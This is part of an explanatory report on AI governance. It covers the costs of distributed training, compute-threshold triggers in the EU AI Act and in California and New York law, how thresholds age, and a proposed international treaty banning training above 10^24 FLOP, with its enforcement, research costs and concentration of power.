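Training over the internet lets many people share the cost of a model, but it does not lower that cost. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency, Covenant-72B would take about 370,000 H100-hours, or $1 million at the October 2026 rental price. Someone also has to persuade people to contribute. Covenant-72B's participants received rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

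Training over the internet removes the need for one large cluster, but at the scale of the runs so far, that need was not much of an obstacle. A company with $1 million could rent 160 chips (20 servers with eight each) in one place more easily than it could recruit 20 partners. Internet training would help more with a run too large for any cluster its organisers could get. They would still need the chips, so export controls on chips would still affect them.

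The largest developers may gain more from the method than small groups do, which could help them stay ahead. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community runs over the internet from runs that a single large company spreads across its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could split a 10-gigawatt run between a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that it would not need to find that much electricity in one place. Google is developing Decoupled DiLoCo partly to cope with chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the method kept 88 per cent of the computing time productive, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could also work around failures.

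The effect on visibility is harder to judge. The runs so far have been very public. INTELLECT-1 showed its progress on a live dashboard, and Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain and exchanged updates through the storage service of one American company, Cloudflare. But frontier training is easiest to notice by its large data centres, which distributed runs don't need. *The Closing Window* names distributed training as one of the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, though this would still take a lot of compute. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which limits how much is available elsewhere. More could become available elsewhere as chips spread, and some researchers have proposed limits on the size or memory of unmonitored clusters.

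## The EU AI Act, US state laws and a proposed treaty: compute and cost as legal triggers

Whether an AI model needs supervision depends on what it can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Lawmakers have therefore mostly used the size of the training run to decide which models to supervise. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban.

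A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the number of parameters and tokens it plans to use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that compute also tends to rise with capability and that outsiders can verify it. It recommends using compute only as a first filter, because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk.

A compute threshold also spares small developers. At 40 per cent utilisation and the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million and 10^26 FLOP about $190 million, so few universities or start-ups will reach either threshold.

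### The European and American rules

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The law classes such a model as one with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

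These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on compute rules, still gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations.

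The American rules use a threshold ten times higher than the EU AI Act's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. It also covered owners of clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

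In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold, drops the cost test and imposes lighter duties. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks they find from using their models internally.

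New York's RAISE Act also began with a cost test. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
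| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans and reports, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Report training runs and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

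A revenue test exempts a company that is still small. It also exempts one that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has not yet sold anything, even if its model is as capable as its competitors'.

### How a fixed line ages

As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, passed the EU's threshold before the EU had finished negotiating the law. Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold that now covers only the largest run will, in two years, cover runs one twenty-fifth the size of the largest at that time.

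This has led to pressure to raise the EU's threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed to the Commission that the threshold be reviewed regularly (2025, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI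 Models*).

Developers can now match abilities that once required more training compute than the EU's threshold while staying below it. DeepSeek-V3, released seven months before the EU's duties began, outperformed GPT-4 with a third of the threshold's compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 were also trained with less compute than the threshold.

How long this takes depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much compute as Grok 4. The earlier formula for falling costs, with compute in place of dollars, gives the time until someone can train an equally capable model at each threshold.

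The table uses yearly factors of 3 and 60, the lowest and highest in *The Closing Window*, and Anson Ho's estimate of 10. The last row refers to a treaty proposal, discussed below, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

| Threshold | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
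| 10^24 FLOP (proposed treaty) | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |

The EU took about three years to turn the Commission's 2021 proposal into law. At the fast rate, the compute needed to train a model with the ability would have been below the EU's compute threshold for the last two of those years.

Qwen 3.5 Flash suggests how far the compute needed for a given ability can fall. It roughly matched Claude Opus 4.1, which was six months older, and it uses 3 billion parameters for each token. Even if Alibaba trained it on 50 trillion tokens, which is a guess, pre-training would have taken 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Post-training would add to that.

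The two trends call for opposite changes to the compute threshold. Raising it keeps the number of supervised companies manageable but exempts more capable models, while lowering it covers those models along with many harmless ones. A threshold set in dollars would exempt capable models even faster, because cheaper chips would let developers do more computing before they reached $100 million.

The Commission's power to designate a model by its capabilities is better suited to models that are powerful but cheap to train. But the Commission must first notice such a model, and if the developer has already published the parameters, the Commission cannot recall them.

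### What the compute count misses

A compute threshold counts every operation equally, although some add much more ability than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. In the earlier example, the large model used 102 units of compute and the smaller one, with far more post-training, used 50. A threshold of 75 units would cover the large model and miss the smaller one, even though the smaller one may well be better at solving problems.

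The EU and California count post-training towards a model's total training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only the large pre-training run, because regulators would otherwise have to measure a model again after each round of fine-tuning. But this leaves out post-training, which accounts for a growing share of models' capabilities.

Reasoning at run time is even harder to count. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing threshold rule imposes duties based on inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. Adding inference to the total would hardly help, because generating a token takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to produce 100 million tokens, roughly a millionth of K3's estimated training compute. A user could buy enough inference for a long cyberattack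 attempt without noticeably changing the total.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a large training run without counting that run's compute toward a legal threshold. The EU's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this amount is small. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens used to train R1's students would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or several times that if discarded attempts are included. The original RAISE bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the compute cost more than $5 million. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's examples costs about $1,200, far below that threshold.

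Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a finished model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For K3, that would be at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training K3 on a billion tokens of new text takes about a ten-thousandth of that compute. The high threshold exempts both the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes and people who remove the safeguards.

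The AI researcher Sara Hooker has called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many of the criticisms but defends thresholds as an easy, imperfect way to pick out models for closer attention. This defence is strongest for companies at the frontier, which are the most likely to reach a new ability first, but thresholds do little about those who reach it a year later.

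Regulators also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 several civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check such claims, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. Inspectors cannot tell how many chips a company used for one model just from how many it owns.

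### Biological models need much less compute

The revoked US order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. Some of these models could assist weapons work, but they can be cheap to train, and a single threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have excluded almost all of them.

Even the lower threshold, for biological models, left out important models. AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the biological threshold and a millionth of the general one. That much compute on H100s would cost about $190 at the October 2026 price. AlphaFold is a scientific tool with many medical uses, not a weapon, but it shows that high training costs never restricted access to some sensitive abilities. The obstacles were expertise, data and laboratory work.

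A lower threshold helps identify the largest biological models, but one low enough to include AlphaFold would also cover an enormous amount of harmless research. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's makes an exception for biology. Governments probably have to judge such models by what they do and the data they use, and rely on controls at later steps, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

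### A treaty that would cap training

The existing laws let developers train models of any size if they meet certain duties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead propose a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, and Aaron Scher also made the estimate of catch-up progress. They mainly fear that a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at every mental task, might pursue goals that lead to human extinction. They say a halt would also reduce misuse.

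Their draft would set these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

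The cluster limit supports the training limits because a person with a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the ban only very slowly. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 50 per cent utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The draft also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would not fit on one at 4 bits per parameter, but smaller models easily would. The draft lets people keep using existing models, partly because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop the use of models whose parameters are already public.

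The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions by its technical body. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run in the middle band, in writing and at the site. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to it. The director could therefore respond to improving algorithms faster than the EU's procedure allows. The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

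The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less compute than DeepSeek-V3 used. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models that had exceeded this limit by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and because they wanted a margin for improvements in algorithms. They compare it to the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in a 1974 treaty.

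*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a compute threshold, which is 10^24 FLOP in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Grok 4 used 500 times the compute allowed under the lowest threshold, but it would be legal under the two proposals with the highest.

### Which losses would be permanent?

Peter Barnett, a co-author of the treaty proposal, has since examined what could make such restraint impossible. In *The Closing Window* he describes 15 developments and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

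| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new training methods or much greater use of reasoning at run time; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of models that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chip production; advances in distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
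| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

Barnett's "catastrophically dangerous" models include those that could greatly speed up the development of an even more dangerous one. Training such a model is hard to undo, even if its developer never releases it, because training leaves many copies on many chips and the developer cannot reliably prove to a rival government that it has deleted them all.

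Releasing a model makes it much harder to control because running it takes so little hardware. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Inspectors can concentrate on large data centres before a model is released, but afterwards they would have to monitor every small cluster that could run a copy.

The developments also reinforce one another. Untracked chips matter more once distributed training lets people combine them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. The political obstacles seem easier to reverse because leaders can change their minds, though dependence on AI could make them less willing.

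Barnett's ratings are judgements, and he gives no probabilities. He finds no clear point at which a loss becomes permanent, so he recommends acting early with measures that cost little now. For example, governments could require new chips to report their location and encourage small buyers to rent remote computing instead of owning chips. That would make chips easier to find, but it would reduce the privacy and independence that some people want from running their own models.

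### Would the treaty work?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their treaty. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and offer a staged version that begins with sharing information. Adoption depends largely on whether leaders come to see superintelligence as Scher and colleagues do. A government that worries mainly about misuse has cheaper options, such as better cyber defences.

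Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, though the limit they propose is 16. They would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and police investigations, but accept that a government could secretly undermine its own search.

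An agreement that works at first may also weaken over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two countries in which one starts six months ahead and computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. After two years, the extra computing power cuts this to 5.7 months, leaving the other country less time to notice and respond.

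Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and in Gan's example the cost becomes too high for voluntary cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures come from an invented scenario with assumed benefits for each country and are not a forecast, but the general problem is still serious for a treaty that may have to last decades. Scher and colleagues recognise a related weakness in their proposal, which leaves chips in use because they thought this more politically realistic. If countries instead destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild.

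### What would it cost research?

The cap would stop some publicly funded science as well as commercial development. Training the Swiss model Apertus, for example, took nearly seven times the compute limit. University researchers could still study existing models and train small ones, but they would need special permission to build an open alternative to commercial models on the scale of Apertus. The restrictions on methods would affect a wider range of research, because a better learning algorithm is useful in many fields.

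Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but think they are necessary in this case. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about two and a half years a single H100 will be able to do what takes 16 today. At Anson Ho's tenfold rate, that would happen in 14 months. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. They propose exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research.

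They explain why a cap on compute cannot last without limits on research, but they do not settle whether those limits can stay narrow. General-purpose methods often come from work with other aims, and officials would have to judge a project's uses before anyone had seen its results.

### Who would hold the power?

The treaty would give governments lists of chips, access to training data and the authority to question researchers. A government could use these powers against critics or to favor its own companies. Other countries would depend on decisions by the United States and China, either of which could block changes the rest wanted. EleutherAI's argument that governments are more dangerous than individuals applies strongly here, because the treaty would restrict everyone else's training while giving those two governments control of the exceptions.

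Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development would concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they expect that between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in existence. To limit abuse of the treaty's powers, they suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research.

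This reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without a treaty. People who expect slower progress would be accepting a definite increase in state power to prevent a private monopoly that might never arise. The safeguards would also need to work inside China and the United States, the treaty's two most powerful members, which would be supervising themselves as well as each other.
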